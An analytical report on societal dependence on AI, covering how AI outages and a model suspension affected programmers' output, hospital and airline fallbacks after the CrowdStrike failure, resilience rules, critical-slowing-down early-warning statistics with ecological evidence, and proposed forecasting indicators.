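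| One day later | 0.82 | 0.57 to 1.17 |
| Two days later | 0.66 | 0.51 to 0.86 |
| Three days later | 1.23 | 0.90 to 1.69 |

Over the first three days, the shortfall totaled 85% of a normal day's releases. On the fourth day the accounts made up only 23%, which could be chance. So an outage of one working day held up releases for three, and most of the missing releases had not appeared by the end of the fourth. Wu suggests that the outage interrupted programs at different stages of writing and testing, which would also account for the second dip.

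Outages barely affected programs that were already running. Trades that exploit price differences between markets continued at 0.99 times their normal rate. Forced sales of borrowers' collateral did drop, but these depend on sudden price movements, and the size of the drop changed with the choice of comparison days. Wu does not explain the drop.

If the pattern holds elsewhere, a country's services could keep running through an AI outage while work on changing them stalled. A bank would seem to operate normally until a new law or a security flaw required it to alter its software, much as New Jersey's benefits system coped until claims surged and the rules changed. Anyone measuring the effects of an outage should therefore count changes completed as well as transactions processed.

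The 0.67 calls for caution because the blockchain doesn't show who was using AI or whether they switched to another supplier, so the figure mixes people who stopped, people who switched and people who never used AI. On Base, a second blockchain, new programs that traders created directly fell to 0.76 of normal during OpenAI's outages, but a broader count covering outages at all the AI developers did not change. However, the same Ethereum accounts kept releasing non-trading programs at nearly the usual rate, which makes a general slowdown on those days a less likely explanation.

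Outages can also show that people have learned from AI. Wu cites a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond in which customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when the assistant went down. Their present unaided performance, one of the four quantities, had risen above its level before AI. Support agents see similar problems repeatedly, so they may have memorised the assistant's good answers. A programmer who receives a different piece of code each time has less chance to do that.

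### Losing a model, a supplier or all AI

A US export control directive cut users off from Claude Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released it. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the government lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Users began to regain access on 1 July.

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 during those three days with 8,908 who used the older Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. It measured the share of their pull requests (proposed code changes) that were merged into the project within a week.

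Fable 5 users switched models within a day of its suspension. Before the suspension, Fable 5 had helped with 82% of the pull requests in the study. During it, about 75% of pull requests listed Opus 4.8 instead, and after Fable 5 returned, programmers used it for only 27%. They opened about five pull requests a day throughout. The success rate was 1.4 percentage points higher with access to Fable 5 (confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3), so access may have made no difference.

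The result is weak evidence about quality. More than 90% of pull requests succeeded anyway, and in a sample of about 2,000, 95% of merged pull requests had their own author's approval. The study is better evidence of how easily people can switch models. But they had had the new model for only three days, and its replacement came from the same company, so the suspension did not test how they would cope with losing a supplier or losing AI altogether.

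Many users could probably cope with losing a supplier, at least for a while. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) found that four popular apps each used several models. In Lee's article, Cheng calls fears that a single outage could shut down the market "unwarranted" because large institutions have competing tools.

The AIDA registry gives a rough idea of how much a second supplier helps. Over 22 months it recorded 887 hours of disruption to OpenAI's services for programmers and 838 hours to Anthropic's, about 5% of the time each. If the two failed independently, both would be disrupted at the same time for about 25 hours a year. Many incidents affected only part of a service, so both should be completely unavailable at once for less time than that.

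AI suppliers may not fail independently of each other. Among incidents with a known cause, 27% began at a cloud company that the AI service relied on, and two suppliers can share one cloud. But 95% of the status reports gave no cause, so the true proportion could be quite different. Users who leave a failed service might also overload the one they move to. And a government that cuts off AI exports could cut off every supplier in its country at once.

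### When computers failed at hospitals and airlines

In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and many organisations needed their manual procedures on the same day. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff still had to repair many of the crashed machines one at a time.

In a 2025 paper in JAMA Network Open, Jeffrey Tully and colleagues at the University of California San Diego reported disruption at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals whose networks they could monitor. About a fifth of the affected services dealt directly with patients. More than half were back within six hours, while about 8% took at least two days. The researchers monitored the networks from outside, so they couldn't measure harm to patients or how well the paper-based procedures worked.

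Hospitals generally kept emergency care going by doing less of everything else. Mass General Brigham in Boston, for example, cancelled all non-urgent surgery and appointments that day. This is a sensible fallback for a day, but hospitals can't postpone cancer operations for months. They should therefore record which work continued during an outage and how long the rest could safely wait.

Airlines found that some jobs were much easier to do by hand than others. Staff in India handwrote boarding passes. Delta struggled to match crews to aircraft because its crew-tracking software could not keep up with the changes the shutdown had caused, and staff had to resolve much of the disruption themselves. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put the cost at $500 million, while its main competitors recovered sooner.

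Delta may have suffered more because it ran more of its operations on the affected computers. Microsoft blamed the airline's old technology, which Delta disputed. The disruption lasted five days, though the supplier's fault lasted just over an hour. If records of AI outages stop when the service comes back, they would miss most of the damage in such a case.

One person can write a boarding pass by hand in a minute, and a hundred people can write a hundred in the same time. Crew scheduling is harder to divide because each change affects the rest of the schedule, so adding people helps less. An organisation that plans to replace an AI scheduler with extra staff should check how easily the work can be divided.

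### Fallbacks that people have to rehearse

Aviation has the longest experience of practising for the loss of automation. The US Federal Aviation Administration has urged airlines since 2013 to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow, but in 2016 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the agency had no adequate way to assess whether pilots were keeping up their manual skills. Since 2019 the agency has also required simulator training in certain manual manoeuvres, such as recovering from a stall, though this requirement did not by itself produce a trackable measure of pilots' skills.

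Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial firms to test their continuity plans for technology failures at least once a year. They must also have a tested plan for leaving any technology supplier that supports a critical function. These rules are likely to cover AI that a bank buys to check payments for fraud, for example.

However, DORA lets the exit plan move the work to another supplier. A bank could pass by replacing one fraud-detection AI with another, even if none of its staff could recognise a suspicious payment. To test both its contracts and its staff, the bank would need to run the exercise twice, once with the second supplier and once with no AI.

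Britain's rules come closer to addressing how much disruption a society could bear. Banks must set the longest disruption they could tolerate for each important service, and since March 2025 they have had to be able to stay within that limit. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run AI-specific stress tests. Such a test would be most useful if it removed AI from several banks at once, because they may all be planning to switch to the same replacement supplier.

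The EU's AI Act will give organisations another reason to practise working without AI. Once its duties for high-risk systems take effect, they will have to suspend a system if they have reason to think it presents a risk. A hospital that can't work without its AI will find this very hard to do, and its managers will have a motive not to look for the risk.

A drill for AI can cause little loss of output. Suppose the translation agency picks 5% of its staff at random and takes away all their AI for two weeks, including the features built into email and word processors. At year-two rates, their output falls by 45%, so the agency loses about 2.3% of its production for the fortnight, or roughly 0.1% of a year's work. The other 95% of staff serve as the comparison group.

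The agency should vary the length of the drills, perhaps from an afternoon for some teams to a fortnight for others, and warn only some of the teams. If the warned teams do much better, they may have finished difficult work early, which they could not do in a real outage. Hospitals and airlines would have to use simulations for anything dangerous, but they could run real drills for rotas, reports and billing.

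### Long outages and rare ones

An outage of a few hours says little about one of several months. Suppose a hospital laboratory receives 100 samples a day and can process 120 with AI or 60 without. Each day of outage adds 40 samples to the backlog, and the laboratory clears only 20 a day afterwards. In general,

catch-up time = length of outage × (daily demand − unaided capacity) / (capacity with AI − daily demand)

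so one day without AI takes two days to clear, and ten days take 20. A ten-day outage would leave 400 samples waiting, many of them probably spoiled. Work that interlocks, like Delta's schedules, could deteriorate faster than the formula suggests because each day's cancellations disrupt the next day's plan.

A long outage could also go better than expected, because people would start practising again, managers would simplify procedures, and retired colleagues might come back. If the translators produced 82 pages a day at the start of a long outage and 95 after six weeks, researchers would have the record of recovery that the skill studies lack. None of the interruptions described here provides such a record. For the largest failures, researchers still rely on imagined scenarios, such as Kim and colleagues' scenarios of national infrastructure breaking down.

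As an AI service becomes more reliable, each remaining failure can do more damage. Suppose a service fails ten times a year, and a hospital loses 20 hours of work each time. The supplier then improves the service until it fails only once a year, but by that time the staff are out of practice and the hospital loses 150 hours when it fails. The annual loss has fallen from 200 hours to 150, but the loss from a single failure has risen more than sevenfold. If the service didn't fail at all that year, the hospital would have no measurement of how much work it would lose in a failure.

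Google's 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering* describes Chubby, an internal service that helps the company's other programs coordinate. Chubby failed so seldom that teams built products on the assumption that it never would. Google's engineers began shutting it down on purpose in any quarter when it had been more reliable than promised, so that those teams would find the weakness while it was still easy to fix. A hospital could do the same by switching off the AI scheduler in one department for a shift whenever a quarter has passed without a real outage.

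## Looking for critical slowing down in the data

Some systems recover more and more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a threshold. Researchers call this critical slowing down, and they have detected it before collapses in yeast and plankton cultures and in a lake. A hospital could look for it by switching off its AI scheduler for one shift every quarter and measuring how long staff take to get back to normal. The trend in recovery time might matter more than how well staff cope on any one day.

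The method is appealing because it might show that a fold is near even if nobody knows where it is. Outside controlled experiments, though, the signal has often been missing or misleading, and yearly skill tests are far too infrequent to detect it.

### Why recovery slows near a fold

The simplest equation with a fold is

dx/dt = a − x²

Here x is the state of the system, such as how much work a profession does unaided on some arbitrary scale, and a is a condition that worsens as it slowly falls towards zero. The state stops changing when x² equals a, so it has two resting points, √a and −√a. The upper one is stable because x drifts back to it after a small push in either direction. The lower one is unstable, and if x falls below it, x keeps falling. The two points meet when a reaches zero and disappear once a drops below zero, after which x falls from any starting value.

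To find the speed of recovery, write x as √a + u, where u is a small deviation from the stable point. Then

du/dt = a − (√a + u)² = −2√a·u − u²

For a small deviation, u² is negligible, so the deviation shrinks at the rate 2√a. That rate falls to zero at the threshold.

An observer can look for critical slowing down without disturbing the system, because random events disturb it all the time. If readings are one time unit apart, the correlation between each reading and the next, called the lag-1 autocorrelation, is e^(−2√a), which rises toward 1 as a falls toward zero. The variance also rises, because disturbances fade more slowly and accumulate. If the disturbances have a constant strength σ, the variance is σ²/(4√a).

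| a | Stable level of x | Recovery rate | Time to halve a disturbance | Correlation between successive readings | Variance (1 when a = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 2 |
| 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 0.67 | 5 |

The distance between the two resting points is also 2√a, so the largest sudden drop that x can survive shrinks from 2 to 0.4.

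Either statistic can rise without a loss of stability. If a stayed at 1 but the shocks became 2.2 times as strong, the variance would rise fivefold. The correlation would stay at 0.14, but it would rise if the shocks lasted longer, as when a flu outbreak keeps staff away for weeks. Analysts therefore usually want to see both statistics rise, although long-lasting shocks can raise both.

### From a list of readings to a warning

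Suppose a firm has recorded the error rate of its unaided work every day for 300 days. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, review the usual way to analyse such a record:

1. **Remove the trend and any regular cycle.** A steady rise in errors, or a bad day every Monday, would otherwise inflate both statistics. Analysts usually fit a smooth curve and keep the deviations from it. A curve that follows the data too closely removes the signal as well, while one that is too stiff leaves some of the trend in.
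2. **Choose a window.** It needs at least 30 to 50 readings to give usable estimates, and half the length of the record is a common starting point. The firm might use 150 days.
3. **Calculate the variance and the lag-1 autocorrelation** for days 1 to 150, then for days 2 to 151, and so on to the end.
4. **Measure how consistently each one rises.** The usual statistic is Kendall's τ (tau), which compares every pair of windows. It equals the number of pairs in which the later value is higher, minus the number in which it is lower, divided by the total number of pairs. A value of 1 means that the statistic never fell.
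5. **Compare the result with simulated data that have no threshold.** The firm fits a model whose recovery rate never changes, generates perhaps 1,000 artificial records from it and puts each one through the first four steps. If 200 of them have a τ as high as the real one, the rise is weak evidence of anything.
6. **Repeat the analysis with other windows and other smooth curves,** and report all the results.

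The standard significance test for τ can't replace the fifth step, because it assumes independent values and neighbouring windows share nearly all their data. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, point out that any large enough set of readings will pass the test whether or not a threshold is near. In one of their simulations of a stable system, the autocorrelation rose with a τ of 0.7 by chance.

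### Yeast, plankton and two lakes

Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, reviewed work suggesting that ecosystems, financial markets and the climate might give similar warnings before sudden shifts, though they called such shifts extremely difficult to predict. Several experiments soon supported the basic idea of early warnings.

The clearest example is a yeast experiment by Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012), reported in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*. Yeast cells digest table sugar outside the cell, which also feeds their neighbours, so a sparse population grows poorly and can die out. Every day the researchers moved a small fraction of each population into fresh sugar solution, and they located the fold directly by varying that fraction. Populations diluted 500-fold to 1,600-fold thrived or went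 extinct depending on how many cells they started with, and those diluted more heavily always collapsed.

As the dilution approached the fold, the populations' relative variation increased more than fourfold. Fluctuations that had lasted less than two days came to last more than a week, so the correlation between daily readings rose from below 0.61 to above 0.87. The variation began to grow at about 1,000-fold dilution, while the correlation rose markedly only above 1,200-fold. Dai and colleagues also found that the populations took longer to return to their stable level. When they added salt for a day, lightly diluted populations recovered and heavily diluted ones died.

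This experiment is strong evidence that slowing down happens near a real fold. It is weaker evidence that an observer would notice the slowing in time, because it used at least 46 copies of the population at each dilution and held the dilution constant during measurement, whereas a society has only one history and its conditions keep changing.

Veraart and colleagues gave cyanobacteria cultures small disturbances to test their recovery. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013) report in *Early warning signals* that the cultures recovered more slowly and their autocorrelation increased as they neared collapse. Models suggest that these cultures have a fold because cells in dense populations shade one another from harmful light.

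In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011) tested for warning signals in a lake. They added top predators over three years to destabilise its food web and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the shift was complete, though the food web had already begun to reorganise by then.

In a later experiment, researchers gradually fertilised a lake until its readings passed warning limits they had set in advance, then stopped. According to the University of Virginia, the readings provided more than two weeks' warning of an algal bloom, and algae growth declined quickly once the nutrients stopped. A lake that the researchers continued to fertilise developed a large bloom. This experiment is closer to what a society needs, which is a warning early enough to act on, but the researchers knew which pressure they were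 applying and could stop it the same day.

### Collapses that happened by chance

Historical cases are easier to find than experiments, but people usually study them because something collapsed. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, show how this can mislead. They simulated a population with two stable states under constant conditions, so it was not approaching any threshold, but in 266 runs it collapsed by chance. When they analysed the readings from just before each collapse, as a historian might, many showed a strong rise in variance or autocorrelation.

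The rise came from looking only at populations that had collapsed by chance. Such a collapse happens when a run of bad luck carries a population steadily away from its normal level. Readings taken along the way resemble one another and lie far from the average, which raises both autocorrelation and variance even though the population's tendency to return to normal hasn't weakened. Researchers can correct for this by including comparable cases that didn't collapse. For example, a study of professions that lost a skill should give the same attention to professions that kept theirs.

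Even when a threshold really is approaching, the signal can be too weak to use. In *Quantifying Limits*, Boettiger and Hastings took three records and simulated many versions of each, some heading for a fold and some stable. They then asked how many of the approaching collapses each method would catch if it raised a false alarm in 5% of stable cases:

| Record | Readings | Caught by rising variance | Caught by fitting a model of a fold |
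|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% |
| Water fleas in a laboratory | 16 | 5.0% | 34% |
| Climate before an ice age | 121 | 5.4% | 100% |

Variance was almost useless for the two real records, because an alarm that went off at random in 5% of cases would also catch 5% of collapses. The model did much better, but it had an advantage in the test because the researchers generated the artificial data from the same equations it was meant to recognise. Nobody can guarantee that a model will match a profession so closely.

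### Stock markets and the Atlantic

Financial markets produce plenty of data, but studies have found mixed evidence of critical slowing down before crashes. Guttal and colleagues (2016) reported that variability rose before major stock-market crashes, but they found no consistent slowing down. Diks, Hommes and Wang (2019) found signs of slowing before the crash of October 1987, but unclear results for the Asian crisis of 1997, the end of the dot-com boom in 2000 and the crisis of 2008. This may be partly because traders who spot a predictable pattern in prices trade on it, which removes the pattern.

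The most public dispute concerns the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north. In 2023 Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen used sea surface temperatures going back to 1870 to estimate that it would collapse around the middle of this century, with a 95% range from 2025 to 2095. In a 2024 paper in Science Advances, Ben-Yami and colleagues objected that temperatures in one region are an indirect measure of the currents, that the older records have large gaps, and that the method assumes a particular kind of threshold. When they allowed for these uncertainties, the estimated date ranged from 2050 to 8065, so they argued that the historical data can't be used to predict when a collapse would come.

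Even with better data, this method usually can't predict when the point of no return will arrive. A falling recovery rate shows that stability is weakening, but estimating a date from it also requires assuming that the decline will continue along a known curve. Changes in measurement can also produce a false decline. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes note that a new instrument with a different margin of error alters both variance and autocorrelation. Records of AI use would have the same problem whenever a firm changed its software.

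### Ten beehives and newer detectors

*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, November 2026) tests the method on a problem that resembles workplace monitoring, in which cheap sensors take frequent readings but measure what matters only indirectly. The researchers studied ten honey bee colonies in northern Italy. Mites infested five, which eventually collapsed, while the other five received treatment and survived. Sensors recorded the temperature inside each hive every 20 minutes. Healthy colonies hold it near 35 °C in summer, so the researchers hoped the temperature would reflect the colony's strength.

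Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the doomed hives, but they rose in healthy ones too. The researchers scored each indicator from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means it separates the two groups no better than chance. Variance scored 0.32 and autocorrelation 0.48 with daily temperatures, and 0.53 and 0.38 with the full 20-minute data. A fall in average temperature scored highest, at 0.57 with the daily data and 0.66 with the full data. If each hive counts as one observation, a score based on ten hives has a standard error of about 0.19, so even 0.66 could easily be luck.

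Proverbio and colleagues also simulated a colony under slowly increasing stress. With one year of data, they found no lasting, statistically significant signal at any sampling frequency. With a record of 10,000 days, the signal took about 1,600 days to become significant, several times longer than a beekeeper could wait. Their mathematical models do predict slowing down, but nobody could have detected it in time. For AI dependence, this is a reason to check first whether a plain average, such as the share of errors people catch, gives the same warning with less effort.

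Conservationists have had similar trouble. *No evidence of critical slowing down in two endangered Hawaiian honeycreepers* reports a failed search for critical slowing down in two threatened bird populations. It also notes that indicators often disagree within the same study, even though many are mathematically related.

Machine learning might extract more information from the same data. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe EWSNet, a neural network trained on large numbers of simulated series, some approaching a threshold and some not. It has outperformed the individual statistics on complex simulations and on some real data. Other detectors learn how much weight to give each statistic. With either approach, the analyst doesn't have to choose an indicator in advance.

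*Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) warns that analysts can tune their choice of data, filters and alarm levels until they detect past tipping points accurately, and then miss future ones or raise false alarms. A detector for AI dependence would be especially hard to check, because there is not yet a documented collapse of this kind in any profession to test it on. Its developers would have to train it on models like those of Huang and Vishnoi, so its results would depend on those models' assumptions.

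The same work on cascades finds cases in which one system shows warning signs but a second system that depends on it shows none. For example, software teams might show signs of critical slowing down while the hospitals that rely on them look stable until the software fails.

### Changes that give no warning

A large enough shock can tip a stable system, however far it is from its tipping point. The previous year's readings would give no warning if a company dismissed everyone who can do a task by hand, or if a government cut off access to AI, as the United States briefly did with Claude Fable 5.

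Small random shocks can also add up and cause a collapse before the system reaches the fold. Suppose the shocks give x in the simple equation a standard deviation of 0.1 when a is 1. The standard formula for such escapes predicts that x would last about 26,000 time units on average before collapsing if a stopped at 0.25, but only a few dozen if it stopped at 0.04. An observer who needed 100 readings with a at 0.04 would probably not get them before the collapse. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) calls this a "race against the clock" and finds that in systems with several interacting parts, the usual indicators may appear only very close to the threshold.

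Some systems can survive a slow change but fail if the same change comes quickly, because they can't adjust in time. Suppose translators could learn to supervise a new AI tool in three years, but their employers replace the tool every six months. A stable way of working may exist at each moment, but the translators never reach it. Because that state stays stable, recovery from small disturbances doesn't slow. *Rate of forcing and the forecastability of critical transitions* (Clements and Ozgul, 2016) studies how the speed of change affects the strength of the warning signals. *Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping* (2026) offers a detector meant to cover these fast cases too, and tests it on simulations of the Atlantic circulation.

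If unaided skill falls by 2% a year and no feedback speeds up the decline, there is no tipping point to detect, and variance and autocorrelation can stay flat even when the loss is serious. Both can also rise without a tipping point, as in a model Boettiger and colleagues describe, where grazing smoothly reduces a plant or prey population.

Smooth decline matters particularly for AI dependence because a point of no return doesn't require a fold. A profession that halves its intake of trainees loses its senior staff gradually, as they retire. Recovery may become unaffordable during this decline even if the remaining staff respond to small disturbances as they did before.

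The indicators can also move in the opposite direction. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe systems in which worsening conditions narrow the range of states from which recovery is possible but strengthen the pull back to equilibrium within that range. Disturbances then fade faster and variance falls as collapse approaches. An office whose results became steadily more uniform could therefore be becoming either more or less resilient.

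### Skill or habit

Park and colleagues suggest monitoring skill measures for critical slowing down as AI approaches their proposed capability threshold of 0.85. This strategy is doubtful under their own model, because they attribute the threshold to random fluctuations that tip people into dependence before the stable skilled state disappears. Such tipping gives no reliable warning.

Skill may also be the wrong thing to measure. When people in the model are close to full skill and delegate almost nothing, a dip in their skill fades at a rate of about α, the learning rate, regardless of AI's capability, K. A temporary rise in delegation fades at the rate γ(1 − K), where γ is how strongly people respond to that capability. This rate falls from 0.5γ when K is 0.5 to 0.15γ when K is 0.85, so the extra delegation takes 3.3 times as long to wear off. If the model is right, a profession could test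 its members' skills after every disruption and see no slowing in their recovery, while they took longer and longer to cut back their extra use of AI after a busy month.

Ecologists have run into the same difficulty. Boettiger and colleagues cite a model of young fish, adult fish and predators in which the warning appeared only in the number of young fish, and only when the random shocks affected the young directly. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) states the general rule that a time series can show a warning only if it strongly reflects the part of the system that is losing stability.

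Critical slowing down could happen while AI use still looks negligible. In the simple version of Frigerio and colleagues' model, with the same numbers as before, the share of people using AI recovers from a disturbance at a rate of 0.19 when 1% of people use it and 0.019 when 4% do. The jump to near-universal use comes at about 5%. The exact percentages are only illustrative, but monitoring that begins after half a profession has adopted AI may be too late to detect the slowing.

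### Why yearly skill tests won't do

If a series has n readings and its true lag-1 autocorrelation is r, the standard error of the estimate is roughly

√((1 − r²)/n)

With 20 yearly readings, the standard error of r, the correlation between each year's reading and the next, is 0.21 when r is 0.37 and 0.17 when r is 0.67. If two separate 20-year periods had those correlations, the difference between them would be 0.30, with a standard error of 0.27. An analyst with 40 years of data could hardly tell the two periods apart, even though the recovery rate had fallen by more than half.

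Variance would rise by a factor of 2.5 between the same two periods, but the rise could still be due to chance. Correlated readings partly repeat one another, so at the higher correlation, 20 readings contain only about as much information on variance as eight independent ones.

The analyst would need about 120 readings in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the change in correlation. Testing more often helps only if the thing being measured recovers quickly. Suppose disturbances to a skill fade at a rate of 1 per year in the first period and 0.4 per year in the second. Even continuous measurement would need about 60 years in each period, because a skill that takes a year to recover goes through few recoveries in a decade. If the same rates were per day, 120 daily readings in each period would be enough, which is eight months in total.

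The method might work only with behaviour that returns to normal within days or, at most, a few weeks. This rules out most measures of deep expertise.

### Series worth trying

| Series | Frequency | Disturbance that should fade | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that people give to AI | Daily, from work logs | A busy week in which they delegate more | People are free to choose, and the tool and its price don't change |
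| Error rate with AI off | Daily, on tasks set aside at random | An unusual type of case or several absences | Tasks are equally difficult, and there are enough of them each day |
| Output after AI outages | After each outage | The outage itself | Outages are similar in length, and records show who waited, switched supplier or worked unaided |

The daily share of tasks given to AI is probably the best measure to use with the usual statistics. Firms can log it automatically, people can change it from one day to the next, and it measures the behaviour that slows down in Park and colleagues' model. It stops being useful if a manager sets a quota, because it then reflects the quota more than people's habits. Outages are too irregular for calculating lag-1 autocorrelation, but the time to return to normal after each one directly measures recovery.

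Error rates are useful here only if they are calculated from many tasks. Suppose a team's true error rate averages 10% and varies from day to day with a standard deviation of two percentage points. If the team does 50 unaided tasks a day, chance adds noise with a standard deviation of 4.2 points. Because this noise is unrelated from one day to the next, it shrinks the measured correlations from 0.37 and 0.67 to 0.07 and 0.12, which are too close to tell apart. With 2,000 tasks a day, the measured correlations would be 0.33 and 0.60. A large call centre might therefore be able to use this series, but a surgical department could not.

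AI models also change too often. Eight months of daily readings would probably span several model releases, and each could shift people's habits overnight. An analyst would have to estimate the statistics separately for each period between releases, which leaves fewer readings for each estimate. Alternatively, some firms could agree to keep one group of employees on the same model for the whole eight months.

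Another solution is to copy the yeast experiment and use many groups at once. A bank with 50 similar branches could record each branch's delegation for five consecutive days, which gives 200 pairs of successive readings in a week. It could repeat this a year later and compare the correlations between successive readings, as long as no new model arrived during either week. Unlike the yeast cultures, though, the branches would not be identical. If some always delegate more than others, the permanent differences look like slow recovery, so the bank would first have to subtract each branch's long-run average. It would also have to remove the effects of events that affect every branch on the same day.

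### Disturbing the system on purpose

Direct tests of recovery avoid many of these problems. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes say that slower recovery from small, deliberate disturbances is the most direct signal that a tipping point is near. It is also harder to confuse with a change in the size of everyday shocks, because the experimenter knows how big the disturbance was. *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability* presents recovery rates as a way to forecast collapse without a good model of the system.

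A firm could test how quickly habits recover after a temporary increase in AI use. Suppose its teams normally do 40% of their tasks without AI. The firm picks some teams at random and asks them to use AI for everything suitable for two weeks, while the other teams carry on as usual. At the end of the two weeks, the chosen teams do only 20% of their tasks without AI. A week later they are back to 30%, closing half of the gap. If the firm repeats the test a year later and the chosen teams again fall to 20% but reach only 25% after a week, the recovery rate has fallen from ln(20/10), or 0.69 a week, to ln(20/15), or 0.29 a week.

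If each figure is accurate to about one percentage point, the five-point difference is well outside the margin of error. With two short tests, the firm would have found what might take 240 daily readings to infer from fluctuations. The comparison teams would also show whether a new model or a busy season had changed everyone's habits.

The firm should keep the tests small and stop them if the teams don't return to normal, since a push towards AI could start the decline it is meant to detect. Small tests also can't show how a team would respond to a large shock. Dai and colleagues' heavily diluted yeast populations held steady from day to day until a single dose of salt killed them. Withdrawing AI for longer in a simulator, where mistakes do no harm, would be a safer way to explore that risk.

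Direct measurement is therefore better wherever an organisation can arrange it. Fluctuations are worth analysing when the data already exist and meet the conditions above, mainly to decide where to test first. If the fluctuations show no trend, a point of no return may still be close.

Even a good test of habits doesn't measure how long people would need to regain a lost skill. A team might return to its usual mix of AI and unaided work within a week and still need three years to train someone who could work without AI. The trial of unaided practice described earlier estimates that time directly, and its result would be useful whether or not AI dependence has a fold.

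## Turning the indicators into forecasts

A falling test score or a slow recovery from an outage becomes a usable warning once someone turns it into a probability that others can check later. Published indicator sets rarely allow this because they mostly track AI's spread or abilities and set no checkable thresholds. Narrow questions with dates work better. Most forecasters have recently expected AI to advance more slowly than it did, so a society that relied on their dates would have less time to act than it thought.

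### What the published indicator sets measure

Kulveit and colleagues want to track how much influence people keep over the economy, culture and the state. For the economy, they propose measuring AI's share of GDP separately from labour's and capital's, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, and how much AI spends without supervision. For culture, they would compare the shares of widely consumed content that come from people and from AI. Their political measures include AI's role in forming policy and the complexity of legislation, which is a rough guide to whether people can understand it.

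Most of these indicators measure how much AI is used rather than how much people depend on it. If AI makes 60% of a company's major decisions, its managers may or may not still be able to make them. Legislative complexity comes closer to measuring dependence, because a court could not apply a law without AI if nobody could understand it without AI. But tax codes were hard to understand long before AI, so the level of complexity means little without a baseline. None of the indicators measures how long people would need to take a task back from AI. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that many of the societal systems involved lack an external reference point, and they give no thresholds.

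*Silicon Boundaries* (Thomä and Caldecott, 2026) borrows the idea of planetary boundaries from environmental science. It defines a silicon boundary as the point where the benefits of AI and related technologies no longer outweigh their contribution to social instability. The first version lists more than thirty boundaries in nine categories, from information integrity to financial stability, but does not yet set thresholds for them. A diagram comparing carbon with silicon gives 1.5°C for the climate but has question marks next to screen time, digital services and computing power.

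This definition doesn't depend on reversibility. A society could cross a silicon boundary and come back, or become irreversibly dependent on something that does far more good than harm, as with electricity. One item on the list does concern reversal, and covers systems with no single off switch, such as AI agents embedded in blockchains, which society could not recall even after the harm became obvious. That item is about whether people can turn AI off, not whether they could cope afterwards. Another item, "stranded skills", is closer to dependence but has no measure yet.

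In the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *AI could push society past points of no return, new research warns* (2026), Thomä also says that the thresholds move, depending on safeguards, alternatives and how society responds. He is probably right, but this makes forecasts hard to score, because anyone who wrongly predicted a crossing can say that the threshold moved. The group, which plans to develop indicators and expert scoring, could solve this problem by fixing each threshold on a stated date and applying later changes only to later forecasts.

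AI companies' usage data are more precise. Anthropic's Economic Index matches conversations with its Claude models to occupational tasks and separates those in which people hand a task over from those in which they work on it with the AI. In the September 2025 edition, the share of conversations in which people handed over a whole task had risen from 27% to 39% in about eight months. This could show where people are losing practice, but the index covers only one company's customers and doesn't measure how well they would work without AI.

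The *AI Safety Clock*, published by the business school IMD, represents how close humanity is to serious harm from uncontrolled artificial general intelligence (AGI), with midnight as the critical point. The clock started at 29 minutes to midnight in September 2024. IMD (2025) moved it to 20 minutes a year later, and IMD (2026) moved it to 18 in March 2026. IMD's staff combine news monitoring with expert judgment to assess how sophisticated and autonomous AI is, what it can do in the physical world, and how well regulation is keeping up.

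IMD's clock doesn't measure dependence or reversibility, and no event could show that it should have been set at 25 minutes to midnight rather than 18. At its average pace since launch, it would reach midnight around August 2028. But IMD doesn't claim to predict uncontrolled AGI, so its absence in 2028 wouldn't show that the clock was wrong. IMD does name developments to watch for, such as agents that run continuously across organisations with minimal human oversight, and someone could write a forecasting question with a deadline about those.

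### Questions with an answer

Two honest people could read the same studies in 2030 and disagree about the answer to "Will AI erode doctors' skills by 2030?" To prevent this, the question's writer has to name a source, a date and a threshold, and say how the question will be resolved if the data never appear. The threshold should also lie near where present trends lead. If it is far away, everyone will answer 1% or 99%, and their answers won't show who understands the subject.

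A warning system could start with these four:

1. **Unaided skill.** Take the first three studies added to PubMed, an index of medical research, from January 2027 to December 2029 that compare colonoscopy centres before and after they adopt AI with centres that never adopt it. Will at least two find that adenoma detection without AI fell by at least three percentage points more at the adopting centres? *If fewer than three such studies appear, the question is void.*
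2. **Entry-level hiring.** In June 2028, will employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations be at least 28% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed ones, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues' payroll series? *If they publish no figure by March 2029, a named economist repeats the calculation with a national survey, using a threshold set today from that survey's own trend.*
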